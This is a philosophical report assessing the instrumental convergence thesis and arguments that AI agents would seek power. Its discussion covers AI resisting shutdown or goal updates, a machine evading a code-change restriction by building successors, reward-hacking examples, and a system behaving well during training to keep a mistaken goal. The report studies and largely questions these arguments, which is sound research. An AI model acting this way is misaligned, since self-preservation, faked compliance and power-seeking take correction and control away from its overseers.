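Step 3 is easy to overlook. Bostrom's statement of the thesis goes straight from step 2 to step 4 with the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get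 away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and states the missing condition. Tarsney holds that we can predict some of an agent's instrumental goals without knowing its final goals if we can predict that it will be at least minimally instrumentally rational. Omohundro's later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also includes the condition in its title. In the online discussion of *Agency is not a natural kind*, one participant suspects that arguments about AI often rest on a hidden assumption that agents will inevitably seek to become rational.

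Step 3 also goes beyond both instrumental norms. Means-end coherence applies only to means that an agent thinks are *necessary*. The chess robot might win more games with a second computer, but it can play without one, so it could be coherent and never try to get one. The desire-satisfaction norm also applies to means that are merely helpful, but it implies only that there is some reason to take them. The prediction depends on agents generally taking helpful means, unless these conflict with something they care about more.

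Omohundro and Tarsney both work with agents that maximise expected utility. For each option, such an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then chooses the option with the highest total. Tarsney admits that this is a substantive assumption, though it concerns how agents pursue their goals and not what the goals are. Whether power would serve most of the goals such agents could have is a separate and partly mathematical question.

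Someone might defend step 3 by appealing to a norm that binds all agents, to what it takes to have a goal, or to the way people build AI systems. Setiya and Velleman were explaining action and practical reason, not predicting how machines behave, so the consequences for AI that this report draws from their views below are its own inferences.

### Whether intelligent agents comply with a norm

Suppose an instrumental norm binds every agent. A very intelligent agent will presumably recognise what the norm requires, so one might think it will comply.

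The last step is doubtful. Bostrom writes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions, "and so act" in ways that make success more likely. But Mara recognised that she had to decide about the alarm and still went on reading, and being more intelligent wouldn't have helped her.

Bostrom could reply that by "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. Perhaps an agent that always worked out the best means but never took them would lack this skill. But if "intelligence" is defined to include taking the means, we need some other reason to expect advanced AI to be intelligent in that sense, since a system might give excellent advice on how to acquire computers without ever acquiring any.

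Bostrom doesn't rely on a norm. He cites Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, and his planning ability is what matters for predicting what he will do.

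Omohundro comes closer to an argument from norms. In his lecture, he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy without improving her situation by her own standards. Omohundro cites a theorem in economics that any agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility is open to losses of this kind. A system that can modify itself will look for such weaknesses and remove them if doing so does not take too many resources.

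The "must" in the theorem describes what an agent has to do to avoid being exploitable, but doesn't imply that the agent will do it. Bostrom points out that agents who don't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker lose little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may save themselves effort. Tarsney is also sceptical that optimisation will turn every agent into an expected utility maximiser.

A further problem resembles the regress that philosophers adapted from Lewis Carroll. Removing one's own irrationality is a means to one's goals. If we are wondering whether a system will take the means to its goals, we can't assume that it will take this one. A system that is already fairly effective might use its abilities to become more effective. So Omohundro may have explained how a tendency to take means could grow, but the system must have the tendency to begin with.

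If Setiya is right, no desire-satisfaction norm binds agents just because they are agents, so this defence of step 3 loses its starting point. His explanation of means-end coherence would still hold, but it applies only to systems whose intentions involve the relevant beliefs, and a system could become coherent by abandoning its goal.

Velleman would give the defence a norm and part of the connection it lacks between that norm and conduct, because the aim that sets his standard is also a motive. This motive moves the agent to do whatever makes sense to the agent. A chess robot that had this aim and accurately thought of itself as a sporting player would be as puzzled to find itself stealing computers as Ines would be to find herself smoking, but a robot that thought of itself as a ruthless competitor would find the theft easy to understand. So if Velleman's theory applied to the robot, knowing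 that more computers would help it win wouldn't be enough to predict what it would do.

### Whether a system that neglected the means would have goals

Donald Davidson held that we can attribute beliefs and desires to people only if we find them largely rational. Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. One of his examples was a chess computer. Even if we know nothing about its program, we can often predict its next move by asking what would be a good move for someone who wanted to win.

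On views like these, a system that mostly failed to take the means to some goal would not have that goal. If the chess robot regularly gave away its queen and ignored easy checkmates, we would have no basis for saying it was trying to win. So if step 1 is true and the system has goals, step 3 must also be roughly true, whether or not any norm binds the system.

But it only has to be roughly true. The robot could have the goal of winning and still miss some good moves, just as Mara could intend to catch her train and still neglect the alarm.

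Interpretation also supports only local predictions. The evidence that the robot is trying to win at chess comes from its games. Suppose it plays brilliantly, then does nothing when someone comes to unplug it. We can still say it had a goal, which was to play well in whatever games people set up for it. That goal fits everything it has done and gives it no reason to resist.

This freedom to redescribe goals can make step 3 true but useless. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls an exchange with the biologist Patrik Lindenfors about a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximising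 paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. This is a fair point about the thought experiment, since the machine is supposed to have no other goal. But we could not use it to predict whether a real machine would switch, because we would already have to know which of the two goals the machine had.

Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, notes that not every theory of agency requires coherence. Theories inspired by Dennett require it because they identify having goals with showing a certain pattern of behaviour. Realist theories identify goals with real representations inside the system, so a realist could allow that a system represents a goal and rarely acts on it. Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that make their representations cohere, but this is a claim about how agents work, and one would have to check whether a particular AI system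 has them.

Setiya could accept all of this. A condition for having a goal is not a standard that agents ought to meet, so the robot that gives away its queen is simply not trying to win, which doesn't make it a bad agent. Velleman's theory might imply more regular behaviour, because his agents also interpret themselves. If a robot aimed to understand itself and took itself to be trying to win, it would have an extra motive to do what someone trying to win would do. Without that aim, its behaviour would be only as regular as it must be for us to interpret it as trying to win.

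### Whether people will build systems that take the means

The most promising defence of step 3 rests on engineering and commerce. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it so that it does better on the tasks they set. If taking effective means improves its results, training will tend to produce a system that takes them. Customers will also prefer that system to one that loses track of its task.

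Tarsney expects people to choose to build AI agents, though he does not think it obvious that every highly capable AI system must be one. A language model is not much of an agent by itself, but developers can place it inside a larger program. The user supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the program carries it out and revises it as results come in. Systems like this can do work that companies now pay people to do. Omohundro adds that inefficiency is a disadvantage under competition, because rivals look for irrational behaviour they can exploit, and that natural selection has a similar effect on species.

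The argument for convergence does not require a norm of taking the means to one's ends. A guided missile corrects its course towards the target, though nobody thinks it has a reason to. Someone could agree with everything in *Reasons without Rationalism* and still expect AI companies to produce systems that neglect the means to their goals much less often than people do. Setiya could therefore be right without refuting the argument. The same is true of Velleman, since a system that his theory does not count as a full agent might still resist being unplugged.

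However, if step 3 rests on how people build these systems, so does the conclusion. If developers train a system to complete programming jobs, we can expect it to take effective means in similar jobs. Whether it would also collect computing power it doesn't need, or obstruct someone who tried to shut it down, depends on what the training rewarded and discouraged, and on how the system behaves in situations that didn't come up in training.

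Defenders of convergence can reply that a system that has learned to overcome many kinds of obstacle will probably overcome new ones, including its developers' restrictions. Omohundro imagines giving a machine a revulsion against changing its own code. The machine might then build other machines to run the improved code. This is a good warning about narrow restrictions, because the machine gets what it wants without doing what it is averse to. But if it were averse to the existence of any improved version of itself, building the other machines would frustrate one of its own goals. The developers would still have difficulty instilling the right aversion and knowing that they had done so.

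Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, describes advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside them, through design, training and deployment. Behaviour that looks like the pursuit of instrumental goals can also arise from an accidental combination of training, users' requests and infrastructure. Fourie concludes that we should manage instrumental goals as features of these systems rather than expect technical fixes to eliminate them.

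*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that stories about convergence usually assume an agent with one overriding goal. Humans evolved without such a goal, and the paper argues that truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible, because pursuing only paperclips would confine a system to a tiny niche.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need that assumption. The superintelligence they describe might care about ten million strange things, none of which is best served by people being alive and free. Resources would help with many of these things, so having many goals doesn't remove the incentive to gather resources. But it does make Thorstad's bank robbery relevant, because an agent with many goals may have some that stealing would frustrate. Thorstad also observes that most people seek some money and very few seek to rule the world. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that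 AI systems would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. That depends largely on which goals training gives them, and we can't learn that from a theory of agency.

### Whether an intelligent system would question its goals

Some philosophers think the argument for convergence is based on too limited a view of AI systems' ability to reason. They object to the picture of a system that reasons brilliantly about means but never doubts its ends.

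In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". A system that escapes human control would need *general* intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. The second premise is true of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal the system has been given. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too.

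Müller and Cannon question whether instrumental intelligence could be dangerous by itself. They point out that the best game-playing programs already far surpass people but threaten nobody, because their reasoning is limited to the board. Omohundro's robot is dangerous only because its reasoning extends beyond the game to its power supply. Müller and Cannon imagine a program that plays the board game Go and can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, but supposedly can't work out that some things matter more than winning. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a system able to reason this far beyond the game would stop there.

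Häggström replies that they confuse being able to consider a thought with accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that we can, but intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" just means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, and an intelligent player will see this. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

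The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary does seem to have a basis. The thought about being turned off helps a system work out how to win, while the thought that other things matter more does not. So a system could search very widely for means without ever evaluating its ends. But their game-playing programs are still a problem for step 3, because they show that a system can be superb at taking means within a game and take none outside it. We should expect this if the tendency to take means depends on training.

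Häggström's reply also depends on measuring "better" by the player's own goal. If some moral truths hold whatever anyone's goals are, a superintelligent player might discover that killing people is wrong, and Häggström leaves some questions about this possibility open. Bostrom suggests that a system could excel at instrumental reasoning but lack any further faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. Müller and Cannon consider the related suggestion that the system might have moral insight without being moved by it. They answer that this additional premise needs its own defence, since some philosophers deny that anyone can really know what is right and be unmoved. The example of the man who smokes his last pack gives the premise some support.

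Setiya's view would weaken the hope that reflection leads to better goals. A Go-playing AI might do everything it set out to do, and so succeed as a rational agent, while caring nothing for people. If good character sets the standards of practical reason, the AI would be reasoning badly, but being an agent would not lead it to notice or care. The claim that agency involves too little to supply standards therefore removes one argument for expecting AI to seek power and one for expecting it to be good.

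Velleman's theory offers a little more hope, because an agent that wanted to understand itself would have a motive to ask why it cared so much about Go. But the link he sees between practical reasoning and morality depends on people needing to make sense to one another. A machine without that need might examine its love of Go, find it intelligible, and keep playing.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think that designers should not aim to build purely instrumental machines. They discuss the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticises the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise, because people are bad at specifying what they want, as King Midas was when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Russell proposes machines that try to find out what people want and remain uncertain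 about it, so that they have an incentive to ask for guidance and to let people switch them off.

Wright and Sparks welcome this but object that people sometimes want things that are not good. They want machines to respond to reasons for adopting one end rather than another. In their view, a machine that takes sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, however well it satisfies human preferences. This is close to Korsgaard's claim that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, though they don't ask for machines with the kind of autonomy Kant attributed to people.

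This would be a weak objection to convergence because, as Bostrom notes, a system may fall short of demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful. Denying that a machine is intelligent won't stop it from turning the world into paperclips. But Wright and Sparks are mainly recommending what to build, and if AI systems tend to take means because of how people build them, such recommendations matter more than any definition of agency. Setiya's theory would affect what following the recommendation would involve. If good practical thought is a matter of good character, designers who want a machine to respond well to reasons would have to give it something like kindness and fairness, and making it a more complete agent would not do that.

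## Which goals would converge if the norm were granted

Suppose we grant a strong instrumental norm and advanced AI systems always comply with it, so that they take the best available means to their final goals. We still can't say what they would do, because that depends on their goals and their options.

### A small model

A robot has two first moves. It can let its owner switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or it can stay on and later choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we treat the values it places on the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the one it values most. Three of the four require staying on, so a robot that always takes the best means will stay on with probability 3/4.

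Now suppose that the robot takes the best means only 60% of the time and otherwise picks its first move as if by tossing a coin. The probability that it stays on is then

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Both figures are illustrations, not estimates about any real system. The 3/4 figure is based on the assumptions that the robot's goals are random, that it can stay on without losing anything and then get whichever of the three outcomes it likes best, and that it always takes the best means. The 0.65 figure is based on the same assumptions about goals and options, but with 60% compliance and lapses unrelated to which move is better.

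Changing the robot's options can matter more than changing how fully it complies with the norm. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and staying on reduces the value the robot gets by 0.25, perhaps because it has to struggle with its owner. A fully compliant robot then stays on only about half the time. If the reduction is 0.5, it stays on about 27% of the time.

### Agents with random desires

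In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, if we knew nothing about her desires. He suspects that a system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than something random, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. Sia places a value on each way the world might turn out and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Gallow represents our ignorance with three assumptions. We expect every possible world to satisfy her equally well on average, we think she is as likely to value a world above that average as below it, and learning how much she values one world doesn't help us predict how much she values the others.

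If Sia faces a single decision between two options, then under these assumptions she is as likely to prefer exterminating humanity to dancing the Macarena as the reverse. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, provided the possible values follow a normal distribution. An action with a certain result is worth as much to her as that result, which could be a great deal or very little. An action with four equally likely results is worth their average, and such averages vary only half as much. The more an action's value can vary, the more likely it is to be the best of several. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities that she chooses each of the three available actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.

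This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list of convergent goals. An agent that improves its own mind can't easily foresee what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance than doing nothing.

Gallow finds another bias in a series of decisions. Suppose Sia is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If she commits to a plan at the start, she will probably wait today, because all but one of the possible plans begin by waiting. If she instead predicts what she will choose later, she will still probably wait, because she will take the first prize only if she prefers it to all the later ones. With four prizes, this case is the same as the small model.

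Sia leans towards having more choices later, which is different from leaning towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play, since playing leads to further choices. It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would give Sia more choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us and a world without them might contain fewer.

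The remaining bias is towards keeping the agent's present desires. This does confirm an item on Bostrom's list, but how much it shows depends on what the instrumental norm requires of an agent whose goals might change.

Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis has some truth to it, but not enough to make catastrophe the default outcome. Similarly, a person who has to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either. The results about single decisions shouldn't count for much against the thesis, because the point of gathering resources is to be in a better position later. The results about sequences of decisions are more relevant, but the prizes in them are not much like money or energy, which can help with almost anything an agent does next.

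### Power as a wider range of possible results

Tarsney offers a way to represent that kind of advantage. From any position, an agent can bring about certain lotteries, which assign probabilities to final outcomes. A position gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. The agent's goals are again random, with no outcome favoured in advance, but Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

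If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some additional ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it, since the agent loses nothing and may gain something. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent can do at least slightly better there whatever it wants, and will choose it with probability 1. Survival plausibly gives more power than death in this sense, because a dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range in every direction, though Tarsney says this involves a good deal of idealisation.

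Gallow objects that results like these are too easy. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is bound to be useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that AI systems will stockpile them. Tarsney answers that the results also apply when gaining power has drawbacks, because an agent that is certain to prefer the more powerful position will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

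Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so one range of lotteries seldom contains another. We can't rely on size to compare them instead, because a larger range is not always more attractive. Suppose that going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries. The first gives a 1/3 chance of A and a 1/2 chance of B, the second gives a 1/6 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B, and both give a 1/6 chance of C. Going down offers more options, but the agent will go down only if it prefers B to A, and a random agent is as likely to have that preference as the opposite one. The extra lottery is no use to an agent that prefers A, whereas each extra outcome in the small model had its own chance of being the best.

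Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should rule that one out, because it is then certain to be satisfied. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise its chance to 1/2, since ruling out another would raise it only to 1/3. Which option agents tend to choose therefore depends on whether they tend to be easy or hard to please, and we can't know that if we know nothing about their goals.

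Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power would be almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence will be more informative about AI agents if they have a good chance of getting such power. It may not be very informative if they live among many other powerful agents, as people do now, and can't hope to dominate them.

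Even absolute power need not come at anyone else's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### Whether we can count possible goals

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the most influential theorems about power-seeking, which concern agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. As Thorstad explains, their method starts with any assignment of rewards to states and considers all the ways of swapping those rewards around. If the region one move leads to contains a copy of the region another move leads to, at least as many of the swapped assignments favour the first move as the second. In these models, a machine that has shut down stays in one state forever,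 so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad objects that this does not yet show that AI systems would disempower humanity. An agent might keep its options open so that it is best placed to benefit people or save the whales.

He also questions the counting of states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most assignments of rewards favour going there. It would follow that we could make dangerous agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that an intelligent agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, we admit that the number of states doesn't tell us what the agent will do.

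The small model has the same weakness. Suppose that a robot can choose among nine harmless dreams after it lets its owner switch it off. If we treat all twelve outcomes as independent draws, the best outcome is a dream with probability 3/4, which reverses the prediction. Or suppose that there are no dreams, but the robot would value the three outcomes of staying on exactly equally. It then stays on with probability only 1/2. The original figure depended on treating those three outcomes as independent draws.

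Thorstad's remaining objection is that the swaps don't show which values real agents are likely to have. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he assigns to those two options, he would rather rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to his options, most of the possible swaps would make him prefer a crime. But it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and his ability to learn about morality, not from a random draw. Similarly, we can't work out how often training will produce a goal that favours avoiding shutdown by counting the possible goals that do.

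Tarsney accepts that the formal work does not show that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random. On that account, the argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that it is hard to be confident, before a system is deployed, that training has removed a tendency most goals would produce. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the theorems are irrelevant. They describe what to expect if we can infer nothing about a system's goals from its training, and defenders then have to argue that we can infer too little to be confident the tendency is gone.

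### What it takes to promote a goal

Even when power would be useful, pursuing it has drawbacks. Gallow isn't likely to pursue a billion dollars, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have replied that acquiring resources will have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about desires we were supposed to know nothing about.

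Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a related problem about reasons. Sharadin assumes that agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of their goals, which is close to the desire-satisfaction norm, and asks what "promotes" means. If an action promotes a goal by making success more likely, we need to know what to compare it with. We can't always compare it with doing nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing, because any message from him would lead to a rejection. Doing nothing promotes his goal, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Other fixed baselines have similar problems, so Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative.

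Acquiring an extreme amount of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. But that reason is dangerous only if those are the agent's only options. Almost everyone has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, but we don't avoid our neighbours because of it, since they have other things to eat. A reason to acquire an extreme amount rather than a moderate amount would be much more worrying, but many goals don't supply one. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a dollar is as good as a million, and if someone wants to be middle-class, a million may be worse than a moderate sum.

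Some philosophers think instead that an action promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to the way the goal represents it. On this view, the case for convergence is weaker still. Someone who wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach makes the world fit that goal better by counting another grain, but not by acquiring a power station.

A defender will point out that some goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, have no upper limit. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Even for an agent that wants more digits, trying to acquire an extreme amount of resources is harder than trying to acquire a moderate amount, and can fail more disastrously.

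*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an earlier statement of the defenders' case, bases the worry on goals of this kind. It explains that a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee, but a system whose goals cover large scales and long periods would have reason to seek survival and resources on the same scale. This argument answers Sharadin's objection by giving up the claim about almost all goals, but it then needs the claim that people are likely to build systems with such broad goals.

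Some modest goals may also lead to extreme behaviour. An agent that wanted a stick of gum at some point next year, and cared about nothing else, might want to guard the shop, stock a warehouse and insure against a strike at the factory, because each step would make success slightly more likely. Sharadin's agent wants its gum now, so it has no time to take these steps. Whether a goal leads to extreme behaviour therefore depends partly on its deadline and on what else the agent cares about, as well as on whether the goal has an upper limit.

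### How much power an agent would seek

A prediction of catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad examines leading informal and formal defences of convergence and finds that none shows that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably do this.

The informal defence he considers begins with how training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One agent was rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Or a system may learn a goal that works in training but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue keys, and when placed where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

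Thorstad agrees that such mistakes happen, but a system with slightly wrong goals can be harmless, for example if it cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. A catastrophic system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. He doubts that mistakes by very simple agents show that advanced systems will go that wrong. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. That is some evidence that language models can recognise what is wrong with such a plan. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could carry out the plan, since a system can give the right answer without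 acting on it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap in the argument about survival similar to the one Thorstad's bank robbery example exposed in the argument about money. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. For example, a robot might want to win at chess but want more strongly to do what its owner asks.

Tarsney gives defenders a partial answer. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than to be attracted to it, so allowing for such attitudes needn't remove the general bias towards power. And a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The second point seems right, because a disaster can be likely enough to justify precautions without being the default outcome. But the first point depends on our ignorance,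 and anyone who has trained and tested a system knows something about what it tends to do. Thorstad's objections show that we can't work out how large the danger is from the proportion of possible goals that power would serve, but they don't show that the danger is small.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Bostrom also expected agents to protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal in the future. Whether agents would converge on protecting their goals depends on exactly which norm we grant.

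Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has. The agent can take whatever means the goal requires while it has the goal, and once it gives the goal up, it no longer needs to take means to it.

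If Mara gives up her plan to travel when bedtime comes and goes on reading, she isn't neglecting the means to her end, because catching the train is no longer her end. On the wide-scope reading, giving up the end is one way to be coherent. On the narrow-scope reading, giving it up means that the requirement no longer applies to her, not that she has complied with it. Neither reading implies that she should have kept intending to catch the train.

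If we think she was foolish to give up a worthwhile journey for a novel, we are criticizing her choice of ends. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* distinguishes ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons, from means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to them. Defenders of convergence are concerned only with means-rationality, so they can't object that an agent had no good reason to change its goal.

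The natural reply is that *before* the change, protecting a goal can be a means to achieving it. Suppose a chess robot aims to win its future games, but its owner plans to update it tomorrow so that it will care only about Go. Tonight the robot believes that it will win those games only if it now intends to block the update. If it keeps aiming to win them but doesn't intend to block the update, it is incoherent in the same way as Mara when she still intends to catch the train but neglects the alarm. The norm still applies to the robot despite the timing problem, because the robot still has the goal while it neglects the means.

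This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the robot must keep its goal. The robot can be coherent by intending to block the update, by giving up on tonight's chess games, or by ceasing to believe that blocking the update is necessary. Means-end coherence doesn't favour any of these over the others. It also doesn't require the robot to block an update that wouldn't prevent the goal from being achieved. If the robot cares only that *somebody* plays good chess, and another machine will carry on playing, it doesn't need to protect itself.

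But the robot may not be able to give up its goal. Enoch tried to stop caring about his country's tennis team and failed. If an AI system's goals are as hard to give up as Enoch's patriotism, and it can't drop its belief about the update, then it can become coherent only by intending to resist. Coherence would then lead to goal preservation, but only because of a fact about the system's psychology that doesn't follow from the norm.

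The norm we granted at the start is stronger. An agent that always takes the best means judges its options by the values it has when it chooses. If the robot can choose whether to accept the update, accepting it is probably a bad option by the robot's standards, since it cares only about chess. The same is true of deciding to give up chess tonight. Southan and colleagues can still say that a goal may change without anyone choosing to change it, as when a person loses interest in a hobby, and that this involves no mistake about means. Defenders can still make the narrower claim that such agents will tend to resist changes they foresee and can prevent, and that resistance is enough to make a machine hard to correct.

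In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan quotes a critic who expects AI systems to have preferences of this self-preserving kind. The critic's formula is E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], the expected total value of the world's states at all future times *t*, judged by the agent's values at the present time, *t0*. The critic thinks that people are roughly like this, that current AI systems seem to be a bit like it, and that we have no good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. An agent could instead judge each future state by the values it will have at that time. It would then have no objection to acquiring new goals, and it might welcome ones that were easier to satisfy. Both agents choose what they judge to be the best means to their ends. They differ in what they care about, so the norm alone doesn't favor either one.

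Another participant in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* suspects that the dispute is only about words. On this view, the agents we should fear want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, and we can predict his refusal without calling it a requirement of rationality. This seems a good answer to the question of whether some dangerous agents would protect their goals, but the convergence thesis was supposed to cover agents with almost any goals. If we count something as a goal only when the agent would resist losing it, we face the same difficulty as with Häggström's paperclip machine, because we would already have to know whether a particular AI system had such a goal.

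Gallow's argument for a bias towards keeping one's desires gives the prediction some independent support. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. She may also care about whether her desires change, so getting *a* with her old desires and getting *a* with her new ones count as different outcomes. If she changes her desires, she gets *a* with the new ones, and if she keeps them, she gets whichever she prefers of *a* and *b* with the old ones. So she changes them only if she prefers *a* with new desires to both of the other outcomes. If we treat the values of the three outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

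This is compatible with the timing problem. In the remaining third of cases, Sia's best option by her present standards is to change her desires, so a norm of taking the best means could not require agents always to keep their desires. Gallow also describes an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button as often as possible, but pressing it gives her a different goal. People often have desires that their other desires give them reason to lose. Ines, for example, would probably be glad to lose her craving for cigarettes. The figure of 2/3 is another illustration, and it would fall if keeping one's desires had a drawback, such as a fight with the people who wanted to change them.

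*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a case in which a system might give up little to protect its goal. Training changes a system according to how it behaves, so a system that has picked up the wrong goal could keep it by behaving as its trainers want until training ends, and then pursue it. The system wouldn't have to resist anyone openly, but this strategy makes sense only if the system plans far enough ahead to care about what happens after training.

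If Velleman's theory applied to the robot, its response to the update would also depend on how it thought of itself. A robot that thought of itself only as a chess player might find it baffling to let someone take chess away, while one that thought of itself as a machine its owner often updates could easily make sense of letting her update it again.

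## What present AI systems show about desire, intention and self-knowledge

The chess robot and Sia are imaginary, but researchers can run experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. To find out whether such a system has a desire or an intention, we need to know what to look for.

- *Desire*: the system has stable preferences, and they guide its choices as its beliefs change. If Mara wants to count some tiles and learns that they are on the opposite wall, she turns round.
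- *Intention*: the system makes plans that persist and limit its later choices, as in Bratman's theory. Once Mara has decided to catch the 7 a.m. train, she stops considering breakfast at home at eight.
- *Practical knowledge*: the system accurately expects what it is going to do, and this expectation doesn't rest on watching itself.
- *Velleman's aim*: the system tends to act in ways that fit its picture of itself, as Ines does when she refuses a cigarette because she has quit.

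These tests concern what a state does in the system, so a system could pass them without being conscious. None of the experiments below was designed to test Setiya's or Velleman's theory, so their implications for either theory have to be inferred.

The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) describes agency itself in a similar way. (Railton is the philosopher who used Carroll's regress against the sceptic.) Chai and Railton list seven capacities, which come in degrees: representing one's surroundings and oneself, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviour, choosing on that basis, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. On their account, a sponge larva that swims towards the light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a little agency, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner.

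Chai and Railton count regulating oneself by norms as one of the further capacities of more sophisticated agents, not as one of the seven, so on their account something can be an agent without being able to follow a norm. This fits Setiya's view, although a constitutivist could reply that a norm may bind an agent that can't yet apply it.

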